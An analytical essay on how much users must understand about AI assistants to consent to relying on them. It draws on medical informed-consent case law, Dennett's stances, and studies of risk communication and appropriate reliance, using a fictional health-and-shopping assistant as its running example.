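# How much must users understand about an AI system before they can meaningfully consent to relying on it?

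## What does a user agree to when relying on an AI?

People now ask AI systems questions they once asked a doctor, a shop assistant or a search engine, and some let these systems send messages and spend money for them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Companies usually attach a short notice to these products saying that the user is dealing with an AI and that AI can make mistakes. Someone who has read only that notice may not have consented to much.

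Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after learning and understanding what matters to the decision. The standard case is medicine, where a doctor generally may not perform a substantial intervention without it, even one that would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another's doing something, under a certain description. A man who agrees to a doctor's touching him as part of a cancer exam has not thereby agreed to the same touch for another purpose. The description matters just as much with software. A user who agrees to "help choosing a good blood-pressure monitor" has not obviously agreed to "a list of monitors in order of commission", though the two might look identical on the screen.

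### Data, advice and action

Suppose a general AI assistant answers health questions, recommends products and can act in the accounts a user connects to it, such as email, a pharmacy or a bank card. A user who has just started taking tablets for high blood pressure asks whether she can take a common painkiller with them. She then asks which home blood pressure monitor to buy and tells the assistant to order it.

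A user who relies on an AI may have consented to three separate things: the processing of her data, taking advice from the system, and having the system act for her. The first covers what the company may store and do with whatever she types. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, observe that data collection is generally a condition of the service, set out in small print that most users ignore entirely. Privacy law and privacy research deal with that problem at length. The question here concerns the last two.

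A user who gets advice from an AI can check it before acting, for example by ringing a pharmacist. When the AI acts on her behalf, she has less time to check, or none. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes assistants that carry out a whole sequence of steps towards a goal, such as organising a birthday party, without the user specifying each step. By the time she looks, the order may have gone through. Even with advice, the chance to check is less useful than it seems for health questions. As Zhou and colleagues point out, people looking up health information often lack the medical knowledge to check the answer, so their real decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all.

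A user talks to the assistant, but the agreement also involves the company that built it and can change it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, treats user, AI and developer as three parties and stresses that the developer keeps control over the system's behaviour, persona and memory for as long as the product runs. Users cannot see the training data or the company's tests, and cannot check that the system works in their interest. They are agreeing to rely on something that the developer may later change for its own reasons. Aguirre and colleagues note that assistants tend to present themselves as working for the user's convenience and benefit, and most people presumably consent on the basis of that description unless someone gives them a better one.

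### Trust and reliance

A user relies on an AI system when they act on its output, or let it act, without fully checking its work. Reliance is therefore a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, use a common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the other's intentions or behaviour to be good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it.

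How much people rely on an AI often doesn't match how much they trust it. Besides trust, their reasons for relying on it include saving time, lightening their workload and finding out what it can do, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Our user might think the assistant is mediocre on medicines but still take its word at eleven at night, when the pharmacy is shut. Or she might trust it and still look the answer up out of habit.

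Philosophers distinguish reliance from trust differently. In the accounts that Manzini and colleagues review, relying on someone means only predicting what they will do from past performance, whereas trusting them means expecting goodwill or commitment, which they can betray. Reliance in this sense requires knowing someone's track record, while trust requires knowing about their motives.

Consent applies to reliance as a behaviour, because acting on an AI's answer exposes the user to harm regardless of how she feels about the product. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system where it is good enough for the purpose and not otherwise.

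### What agreeing changes

The medical model of consent fits the ordering of the monitor fairly well, because another party acts in the user's affairs with her permission. It fits the painkiller case less well, because she takes the pill herself, relying on an answer, and nobody does anything to her.

The closer legal idea is assumption of risk, the principle that people cannot complain of a harm they willingly exposed themselves to. *Assumption of Risk, After All* (Dorfman, 2014) likens it to a rule about ownership, under which whoever assumes a risk becomes its owner and any resulting harm is no longer a wrong. One person's choice to face the risk is enough, without a contract between the two sides.

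In both cases, a user who agrees accepts a risk that would otherwise have been imposed on her and takes on some of the responsibility for the outcome, though lawyers dispute how much. Some critics of the doctrine argue that agreeing to face a risk is different from agreeing to release the person who created it. This seems a fair point about AI, since a user can know that the assistant gets some drug questions wrong, ask anyway, and still expect the company to answer for careless testing. Dorfman considers the objection misplaced or at least overblown, but the article defends the doctrine for negligence and expressly leaves product liability aside, so it does not settle the matter for a commercial product.

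The doctrine's requirement that the risk be known carries over more securely. Dorfman's test is whether this particular person chose to face a risk she knew about, not whether her choice was reasonable. On that test, a user who knows only that answers may be wrong has accepted, at most, the risk of wrong answers. She has not accepted the risk that a seller paid for a recommendation, because she did not know that risk existed.

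### Three explanations of the same assistant

What she knows depends largely on what someone has explained to her, and at least three quite different accounts of this assistant could all be true at once. The notices below and their figures are fictional.

A functional explanation describes what a system is for, what it can do, how well it does it and where it fails.

> This assistant answers health questions but cannot examine you. It also suggests products, and it can send email and place orders from the accounts you connect. About one in twelve of its answers on combining medicines is wrong or incomplete, and errors are more common if you take more than three medicines.

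An incentive-level explanation describes whose interests a system serves: those of the people who built it, who pay for it or who give it instructions.

> The company that runs this assistant earns money from your subscription and from sellers, who pay a commission when you buy something the assistant recommends. It trains the assistant partly on how highly users rate its answers. No drug company pays for the assistant's answers about medicines.

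Gulati and Oliver propose that people think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople rather than as companions or assistants. They argue that the deploying organisation sets a chatbot's objectives and that the user's well-being is rarely the aim. "Rarely" is probably too strong as a general rule. Manzini and colleagues note that developers typically do want to serve their users, who might otherwise go elsewhere, but that this motive competes with others such as profit. The balance between these motives will differ from product to product, so a user would want to know about the incentives behind the particular one she is using.

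A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal process that produces a system's outputs.

> The assistant is a language model, a very large mathematical function that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely next piece. Its settings come from training on an enormous collection of writing, and then on people's ratings of its answers. To place an order, it writes a command that ordinary software carries out.

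That notice describes the process in general. A mechanistic explanation can also cover a single output, for instance by tracing the steps that led the assistant to rank one monitor above another.

These accounts overlap a little (the ratings appear in two of them), but none can replace the others. Nobody could work out the commission from the mechanistic notice, or the error rate from the incentive-level one.

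### Dennett's stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) draws a similar division between three ways a chess player could predict a computer opponent's moves. From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player works from what the machine's parts are for and assumes that each works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, and asks what the best move would be.

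Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, saves labour but adds an assumption at each step. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions, and an intentional-stance prediction can also fail because the machine was poorly designed.

Mechanistic explanation roughly corresponds to the physical stance, functional explanation to the design stance, and incentive-level explanation to the intentional stance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on the same three stances, in which videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

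A mechanistic account of an AI assistant fits Dennett's physical stance only loosely, because it rarely describes anything as low-level as voltages. When it refers to a function that picks continuations or software that carries out commands, it describes parts by their jobs, which Dennett would place in the design stance.

Dennett's intentional stance is a looser match for an incentive-level explanation. His stance concerns the machine's own goals, such as checkmate, while an incentive-level explanation covers both the assistant's goals and those of the company and the sellers, who are not part of the machine. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) found that Dennett's own examples of the design stance only sometimes include a designer with intentions, so they split the stance in two. Their "teleological design stance" assigns purposes to a thing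 and its parts. Their "intentional designer stance" adds a rational designer who has goals and beliefs and gave the thing those purposes. The second is closer to an incentive-level explanation, but it still leaves out the sellers, who pay but have no part in the design.

Dennett remarks in an aside that when a product is designed to break down after a certain time, malfunctioning is in a sense part of its proper functioning. Much the same is true of an assistant that puts the high-commission monitor at the top of the list, so a user who asks whether it is working as designed can truthfully be told that it is.

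### Two classes of harm

Suppose she buys that monitor, and it is more expensive and less accurate than the one she would have chosen from an unbiased list. This is a conflict-driven harm, which arises because the system serves someone else's interest. Manzini and colleagues describe a similar case in which the user thinks of the assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access.

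A capability-driven harm results from what a system can do or fails to do, and nobody gains from it. Sometimes the cause is an error. For example, an assistant might wrongly tell a user that a painkiller is safe to take with her tablets, and her blood pressure rises. No seller profits from the mistake, and the company would much rather have avoided it.

Sometimes an AI system can do more than the task needs. To order one monitor for a user, the assistant needs an address and a way to pay. Through the accounts she connected, it can also read her email, cancel a repeat prescription and write to her doctor, and it could do any of these if it misread an instruction. Updates can add such abilities after she has formed her understanding of what the product does. Manzini and colleagues mention the abilities to start a payment and to imitate the user's voice on a phone call.

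Their paper divides the grounds for trust into competence and alignment. The two classes of harm closely match that division, except that Manzini and colleagues also count accidents as alignment failures, such as when a medical assistant gives plausible but unsafe advice because its developers trained it on a forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. If we classify harms by who gains, that case is a shortfall, like the painkiller. Classifying by who gains is better where consent is concerned, because it shows which harms a notice about money could have warned her about.

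### Why "this is an AI" is none of the three

Identity disclosure means telling users only that they are dealing with an AI. Manzini and colleagues report broad consensus that AI systems should readily disclose this. The disclosure corrects one serious mistake, since a user who believed that a nurse was typing the answers would also assume that the writer had a nurse's training and professional duties.

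A user who is told only that she is talking to an AI knows what kind of thing she is dealing with, but not what this assistant is good at, who earns money from it or how it arrives at an answer. Adding that AI can make mistakes is a small step towards a functional explanation, but it leaves out how often the mistakes happen and on which subjects. The warning is equally true for questions about soup and drug interactions, and for assistants that take commissions and those that don't, so it doesn't help her decide which of her questions to ask or whether to hand over her bank card.

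## What must people be told, and what must they understand, for consent to count?

The usual notice tells users too little, but that doesn't mean the company must tell them everything. Doctors face a similar problem, since they know far more about a treatment than they could pass on to a patient. Courts have spent more than sixty years working out how much doctors must tell patients, and the test they arrived at is a good place to start for AI systems.

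### The parts of consent

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five parts: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. Voluntariness rules out manipulation as well as coercion, and authorisation requires the person to give permission, not just fail to object. Kaye (2020) uses almost the same list in *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*.

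People also use "informed consent" to mean two different things. One is a person knowingly and freely authorising something. The other is meeting the rules set by a hospital or legislature, for example by signing a form. A patient who signs without reading has met the rules but authorised very little. A fifteen-year-old might understand an operation perfectly and still be too young to give legally valid consent. A user who clicks "I agree" has also met a set of rules, but whether she has authorised anything depends first on what the company told her.

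### Who decides what a patient should hear

In 1955, after surgery for breast cancer, Irma Natanson had radiation treatment with radioactive cobalt, then a new therapy, and suffered severe chest injuries. Her radiologist testified that he had known he was "taking a chance", and she and her husband testified that he had not mentioned any danger. Her lawyers wanted the jury told that a doctor must disclose everything he knows that affects the patient's interests. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Supreme Court of Kansas adopted a narrower rule, that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. This physician-based standard lets the medical profession decide what patients are told.

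The leading case for a patient-based standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain had agreed to a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. His surgeon did not tell him that about one patient in a hundred ends up paralysed. After the operation and a fall from his hospital bed, he lost the use of the lower half of his body, and years later he still walked on crutches. The surgeon thought mentioning the risk was bad practice because it might put patients off surgery they needed.

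The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and suspected that expert witnesses would present their personal opinions as custom. They also objected that a professional standard gives the patient's decision to the doctor. Under their test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that US states are still split about evenly between the two standards, although the distinction can blur in practice.

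The UK Supreme Court sided with the patient in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician routinely did not mention this risk to patients, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen severely injured the baby.

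Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, used the reasonable-person test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. They took this addition from an Australian case about a woman who was blind in one eye and risked losing her sight in the other.

Their best argument is that doctors had treated two separate judgments as one. The likelihood and severity of an injury are medical questions, but whether the patient should be told about the risk is not, because her decision may depend on things unrelated to medicine. The same seems true of AI companies. Their engineers know better than anyone how often an assistant gets drug questions wrong, but this gives them no special authority on whether a user would want to know.

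### How much is material

Neither court set a numerical threshold. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges said that the materiality of a risk "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on the kind of harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit, and her alternatives. They cited an earlier case about a 1% risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause brain damage, in which a judge observed that a patient might consider that risk substantial even if her doctor did not.

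So the invented figure of one wrong answer in twelve on combining medicines means little by itself. The same error rate could be trivial for recipe substitutions, but it probably matters a great deal to someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure, has no pharmacist to ask and is about to take another medicine.

The D.C. Circuit also refused to require "full" disclosure, which it thought unrealistic for doctors and mostly useless to patients. A doctor need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection after surgery, or dangers the patient has already discovered. The standard AI notice contains a warning that AI can make mistakes, which most users have presumably heard by now, so it is similar to a warning that a court might allow a doctor to omit.

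Doctors may also stay silent in an emergency, or when hearing the information would seriously harm the patient. The judges in both cases were wary of the second exception, since a doctor could use it to withhold anything that might lead the patient to refuse. A patient may also decline to hear the risks. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed compare her to someone who ignores the leaflet that comes with her medicine.

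Cohen discusses a proposal to build on that right by first asking patients whether they want to know how the doctor reached a recommendation, and explaining the role of AI only to those who say yes. Cohen doubts that people know whether they want information before they know what it is. A "learn more" link has the same weakness, because a user who doesn't know that sellers pay commissions has no particular reason to click on it.

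### What a patient has to prove

To win damages in the United States, a patient must generally establish four things:

- The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard required.
- That risk then materialised.
- Had she known, she or a prudent person in her position would not have gone ahead.
- No exception, such as an emergency, excused the silence.

The judges in *Canterbury* preferred to ask what a prudent person would have done if warned of the risk, because an injured patient will nearly always believe that she would have refused the treatment. Mrs Montgomery had unusually good evidence of what she would have done, because her own obstetrician testified that a warning would have led her patient to ask for a caesarean.

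These hurdles make the lawsuit much narrower than the ethical question. Suppose the blood pressure monitor works well and our user would have bought it even if she had known about the commission. She has lost nothing and could not win damages under these rules, but her agreement still rested on a false understanding of what the list was. Materiality is the part of the doctrine that helps us judge whether her consent was any good, while the rest mostly concerns who owes damages.

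### Why nobody has to explain aspirin

In *Canterbury* the judges listed the topics a doctor should cover: the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives, and the likely result of leaving the condition untreated. Cohen's summary of what most US courts look at adds the diagnosis and the benefits. Neither list includes how the treatment works inside the body. The patient does need to know what the surgeon will do to her, such as cutting out part of a vertebra, because that is the act she is permitting, but she can know this without knowing why it should relieve the pain.

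Aspirin shows why this is reasonable. Doctors recommended it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, and nobody thinks this made their patients' consent worthless. (Cohen makes the same point with aspirin, but writes as if its mechanism were still unknown.) General anaesthetics are a better current example, since scientists still only partly understand how they work and patients consent to them every day. To decide whether to take a drug, a patient needs to know how likely it is to help and what it might do to her. Few people would change their minds about aspirin after learning about prostaglandins, but they might after learning that it can cause stomach bleeding.

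The doctor does need good reason to believe that the treatment works. Cohen imagines a doctor who chooses drugs by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know that. Early aspirin also came without an explanation of how it worked, but there was plenty of evidence that it did. The evidence may even be second-hand, as when a doctor who has never read the trials relies on a regulator's approval. Whether this reasoning also excuses opaque medical AI is disputed.

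Trial participants seem to have similar priorities. Kaye describes a survey at 54 research sites in seven Asia-Pacific countries, in which participants considered risks and benefits more important than the general nature or technical details of the research.

Others would require more explanation. In 1989 Howard Brody proposed a "transparency standard", under which doctors would think out loud in language the patient could follow, disclose the actual basis for their recommendation and answer questions about it. For AI, this might require explaining how the system reached its conclusion, which nobody can do for some systems. On a more modest reading, the doctor could say that she is relying on a tool she can't explain, and why she trusts it. Cohen finds the proposal interesting but points out that doctors break the standard all the time, since they rarely mention the colleagues and journal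 articles that shaped their advice.

### Does she have to understand it?

The law is stricter about telling people things than about making sure they understand. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must take reasonable care that the patient is aware of the risks. The judges said the information must be comprehensible, and that a doctor does not meet this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. But the duty is only one of reasonable care, so a doctor who clearly explains the risks to someone who isn't listening has probably done enough.

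The written standards of research ethics are more demanding. Bossert and Strech (2017), in *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent*, cite international guidelines that require researchers to ensure that volunteers have "adequate understanding of the material facts". The traditional reasoning starts from autonomy. If consent matters because it lets people run their own lives by their own values, then giving them information they don't understand is not enough.

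Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements with separate purposes. The person asking for consent must disclose the relevant facts so that they don't control the other person's choice by hiding or distorting them. The person giving consent needs to understand far less: roughly, that someone is asking their permission, what for, and how to give or refuse it. On this view, a patient whose mind wandered during an honest and clear explanation of the risks has still given valid consent.

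In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill regard consent as a waiver. A patient who agrees to an operation sets aside, for that purpose, the rule that would otherwise forbid the surgeon to cut her, and every other rule stays in force. They also object to treating information as a thing that one person hands to another. They see informing as a kind of communication, to be judged by ordinary tests such as whether the speaker was truthful, intelligible and relevant to this listener, and a forty-page form can fail those tests even if every line is accurate.

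Kaye, writing about trials in emergency obstetric care, concludes that understanding is important but neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent, and may have to be weighed against other values. Kaye still thinks volunteers must understand that doctors do not know which treatment is better, that the trial is an experiment to find out, and that they may not benefit from it. But their consent may still be valid if they do not understand randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment.

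How much understanding a user needs probably depends on what her agreement is meant to do. Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement is plausible for permission. If the assistant honestly and clearly asks whether it may order the monitor, and she says yes, it has her permission, even if she ignored half of what it said about returns. Their view is less helpful when a company wants to claim that she accepted a risk. Dorfman's test for assuming a risk depends on what the particular user knew, so a warning about drug interactions would not be enough if she never took it in. A company could therefore have valid permission to act for her but no basis for telling her that she accepted the danger of its medical advice.

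Another limit on how far a company could take the minimal view is that honest disclosure has to be an attempt to tell people something. A notice is hard to describe that way if the company knows from its own logs that hardly anyone opens it.

### How much trial participants understand

Clinical trials should be close to a best case for informed consent, because an ethics committee reviews the consent form and a researcher usually goes through it with the volunteer. Participants' understanding is still mediocre. Kaye reports that a systematic review of 103 studies found that about 60–70% of participants understood things such as the study's purpose, its risks, and whether other treatments were available. Another review, of surgical and clinical trials, found that only around 50% understood the components of consent.

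The details of what participants misunderstood are more worrying than the averages. In a study of women testing a barrier contraceptive, most knew that they were taking part in research and that it carried risks, but few understood how likely they were to become pregnant while using it. In a diabetes trial during pregnancy, participants were unaware of the risks or played them down, and did not realise that the drug's use was non-standard. These women knew that something could go wrong but not how much, and the warning that "AI can make mistakes" leaves users knowing about as much.

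The percentages deserve some caution. Bossert and Strech point out that researchers have no agreed definition of understanding, which makes their studies hard to compare. Most of the studies test knowledge or memory, so a volunteer who understood everything when she signed but forgot it by the interview may count as a failure. Few measure whether people felt they had understood, which can differ from actual understanding because people may overestimate or underestimate how much they understood.

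Even with generous allowances, a large minority of trial participants miss important facts. If valid consent always required understanding those facts, many trials would be running without valid consent. Some will see that as a scandal, and others as evidence that the requirement is too strict. A consumer notice is unlikely to inform people better than a researcher who talks to them in person.

### What doctors owe patients about AI

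Cohen asked in 2020 whether a US doctor who uses AI to form a recommendation must tell the patient. In Cohen's example, a surgeon recommends that a man with prostate cancer have his prostate removed and carefully explains the risks, but never mentions that the recommendation came from an AI system's analysis of the patient's records. No court had decided such a case, so Cohen looked to the closest existing ones. The answer depends heavily on which of them is used for comparison.

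If the AI is like a journal article or a half-remembered lecture, the surgeon has no duty to mention it. Doctors draw on such sources constantly, and a patient would find it odd to hear them all listed. Cohen finds this comparison hard to rebut, even under the patient-based standard.

A more promising comparison is with an inexperienced doctor. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor*, a 1996 Wisconsin case, a surgeon told a patient that he had operated on aneurysms like hers "dozens" of times, but hers was a more difficult kind. She became quadriplegic. The court held that a reasonable person would have considered his experience material because it affected the risk of the operation. This reasoning might extend to AI. In 2018, regulators approved IDx-DR, a system that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes and lets doctors who are not eye specialists do the screening. If a doctor is only competent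 with the machine's help, perhaps the patient should know about the machine. But most US courts have rejected claims like Johnson's, reasoning that only information about the procedure itself is material.

Cohen also considers substitute surgeons. In the New Jersey case *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a man had asked for a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. The court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. More recently, in *Hurley v. Kirk*, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma required a doctor to get consent before using a non-doctor for significant parts of an operation. By the same reasoning, a patient arguably must also know when software takes over.

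This seems the best of the three comparisons, and Cohen would choose it if forced to argue the patient's side. It is strongest when the doctor automatically adopts the AI's recommendation, and it weakens as the AI becomes one consideration among several. But the existing cases are about surgery, where patients expect a particular surgeon, and some states limit the whole doctrine to surgery and other invasive procedures. To extend the comparison beyond surgery, Cohen imagines a patient who books a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's opinion. Many people would feel cheated, though perhaps because they suspect the junior doctor is worse.

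Cohen's conclusion is that current US doctrine does not generally require doctors to disclose their use of AI. A claim becomes more plausible in some circumstances:

- The patient asks about AI and the doctor misleads her.
- The AI makes the decision, or comes close to it.
- The hospital uses the AI for some purpose that may conflict with her health, such as cutting costs, which resembles the cases on doctors' undisclosed financial interests.
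- The doctor has no good reason to believe that its recommendations are right.

Even then, the patient would have to prove that the undisclosed risk occurred and that she would have chosen differently. Cohen also doesn't think doctors should disclose everything to be safe. The list of things patients don't care about is very long, and reciting it would make the important information harder to notice.

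Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, raise a good objection to relying on disclosure when the doctor lacks grounds for trusting the AI. They agree that a reasonable patient would want to know, but they think the doctor should not use such a tool at all, even with the patient's permission. Patients are in no position to assess whether a system is safe and effective. Consent has a proper role only after someone has established that it is, and only where the patient has a real choice, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking a therapist. Consent has little role when an automatic sepsis alert runs on every patient in the hospital.

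Consumer AI companies could misuse disclosure in the same way. An accurate warning that an assistant is unreliable on drug interactions is better than no warning, but it does not replace making the assistant more reliable or having it decline such questions.

### From the clinic to the app

Cohen's patient at least has a doctor, but our user types her question directly into a product, without several of the things that make medical consent work.

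Unlike a patient, someone using an AI assistant has no professional in the room to notice that she looks puzzled or ask whether she has understood. The D.C. Circuit also based the duty to disclose partly on the patient's dependence on her physician, a kind of trust that carries heavier obligations than ordinary commercial dealings. A software company would say that its dealings with users are ordinary and commercial. However, an assistant may be well placed to meet the part of the *Montgomery* test about the particular patient. If she has mentioned her blood pressure tablets, the assistant has the information it needs to warn her about a painkiller that could raise her blood pressure. A general notice written months earlier would not include that information about her.

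Unlike a patient, the user also doesn't agree to any single procedure. The judges in *Canterbury* assumed that the duty to disclose arises when a patient is deciding on a particular treatment. Someone who signs up for a general assistant to plan a holiday may ask it about medicines half a year later, when little of what was material to the holiday is still material. Courts do let one consent cover many small steps, and one held that a woman who enters hospital to give birth need not consent separately to the use of forceps. But a birth has a known purpose and an end, so she can form some idea of what it may involve. It is much harder for a user to form such an idea about an assistant that answers anything and acts in whatever accounts she connects.

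Patients usually agree to an operation once, while people may consult an assistant every day, so the risk of a bad answer accumulates. At the invented error rate of one in twelve, a user who asks a single question about combining medicines has about an 8% chance of a wrong or incomplete answer. If she asks twelve questions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%. She may agree to the risk of a single question without considering the total. She can learn from experience only about the mistakes she notices, and an update may change the error rate.

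Voluntariness can also suffer in ways that better information doesn't fix. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) apply informed consent to social robots, which imitate people by smiling, holding eye contact and so on. They cite an experiment in which people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background. They worry that such behaviour triggers social instincts that people can't switch off by knowing about them, much as viewers grow attached to characters they know to be fictional. They think physical robots have a stronger effect than characters on a screen, so their argument may apply less strongly to chatbots. Still, some of their evidence comes from the companion chatbot Replika. When the company removed erotic conversation from the app in 2023, users who presumably knew they were talking to software were so upset that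 the company posted information about suicide prevention.

Companies generally ask for agreement through terms that hardly anybody reads. In medicine, Spector-Bagdady and London say that patients rarely read or understand "front-door consent", the bundle of forms they must accept before a clinic will see them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all missed the clause, and most agreed to the terms.

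## How can one tell whether an explanation has informed anyone?

Suppose our user is one of the few people who read the notice, including the line about one in twelve answers on combining medicines. She might misread the figure or forget it by the weekend. She might also understand it perfectly and ask about the painkiller just as she would have without it. Researchers have measured whether people understand an explanation, remember it, and act differently because of it, and a study reporting that an explanation "worked" could mean any of these.

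### Five outcomes

An explanation can succeed or fail in at least five ways:

- **Noticing.** She sees the notice and reads some of it.
- **Recall.** She can repeat it later without looking.
- **Comprehension.** With the notice in front of her, she can say what it means, for instance how many wrong answers to expect in twelve.
- **Changed attitude.** She trusts the assistant more or less than before, or feels better informed.
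- **Better decisions.** She relies on the assistant where it is good enough and not elsewhere.

People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, used most of them in one experiment. They gave 2,305 UK adults figures on the benefits and harms of either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccine for older people. Half saw the figures in a simple table, and half read them in prose. While they could see the figures, the table group answered 79.6% of the questions correctly and the prose group 69.7%. About six weeks later, without the figures, they scored 29.8% and 27.7%, and hardly anyone in either group could give an exact number. The groups barely differed in how informed they felt, how much they trusted the information, or whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative.

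Neither treatment was clearly the right choice, so the unchanged decisions don't count against the table. It is more troubling that the prose readers felt about as well informed despite understanding less. Asking users whether a notice was clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether it informed them.

People can misunderstand even a short message. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, cite research on European guidelines that call a side effect "common" if it affects 1–10% of people taking a drug. Patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%. Numbers are safer, but people can misread them too. Some of Brick and colleagues' participants apparently mistook "out of 100 children" for the size of the trial and objected that 100 people were too few for a study.

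In a talk summarised by the National Academies, Lipkus complained that specialists spend much time on how to communicate risk and little on what the outcome should be. For consent, the most important outcome is that users understand the material facts. Remembering them matters less with an AI assistant than with a leaflet, because the assistant can repeat the warning when the question comes up. Consent doesn't require a good decision, since competent adults may take foolish risks if they know about them. Decisions are still useful evidence, though, because if a supposedly material fact never changes what anyone does, either people haven't understood it or it wasn't very material.

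### Why lower trust is not enough

Many studies of AI warnings measure trust, which takes only a questionnaire. But a fall in trust doesn't show that a warning has informed anyone, even if people trusted chatbots too much before. Zhou and colleagues' risk cards for health chatbots, for example, lowered trust without making people more confident about when to rely on one. A warning can also alarm a user so much that she stops asking about medicines altogether, losing eleven good answers for every bad one she avoids.

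To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know how often people follow a system when it is right and, separately, how often they follow it when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 308 US adults, who each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants were not told that Theta was wrong half the time. It gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

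| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An "explanation" here means the reasons given for an answer, such as population figures for Brazil, not an account of how Theta works or who pays for it. These reasons made people agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

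The gain was modest. On average across the two columns, people's final answers were correct 44.5% of the time with bare answers, 47.7% with explanations and 52.6% with sources. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. The links were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one.

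Participants' confidence in their final answers would have been a misleading measure of whether they had been informed. When Theta was wrong, explanations and sources raised confidence by about the same amount, but only sources made people less likely to follow Theta's mistake.

### When a fact should change her decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a more exact version of the courts' reasonable-person test of materiality. Suppose our user gains B if she relies on the assistant and it is right, and loses L if it is wrong. If she doesn't rely on it, she gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance of an error, her expected gain from relying is

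(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive only if p is below B/(B + L), so she should rely on the answer only if the error rate is below that value.

Suppose a painkiller that is safe with her tablets is worth 10 to her and a bad reaction is worth −90. The threshold error rate is then 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If she believes the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, her expected gain is 5 and she should rely on it. If the true figure is 15%, she has an expected loss of 5 instead, so telling her is material. She should still go ahead if she learns that it is 8%, because her expected gain only falls to 2.

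The invented error rate of one in twelve, about 8.3%, is just below her threshold. Someone with weak kidneys might lose 190, which lowers the threshold to 5%, so the same error rate is a reason not to rely on the answer. For a recipe substitution with a gain of 10 and a loss of 2, the threshold is 83%, so almost no realistic error rate would matter. This fits the rule in *Montgomery* that materiality depends on the particular patient and can't be reduced to a percentage.

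The threshold is too strict as a definition of materiality, though. A reasonable person might well attach significance to news that cuts her expected gain from 5 to 2, even if she would go ahead anyway. Whether she would have gone ahead is closer to what a patient must prove to win damages. Small facts can also add up. If one piece of news would move her estimate from 5% to 8% and another from 8% to 11%, a company that left out both because each seemed immaterial on its own would have hidden something that should change her mind. It seems safer to say that a fact is material if it moves her across the threshold, but may be material even if it doesn't.

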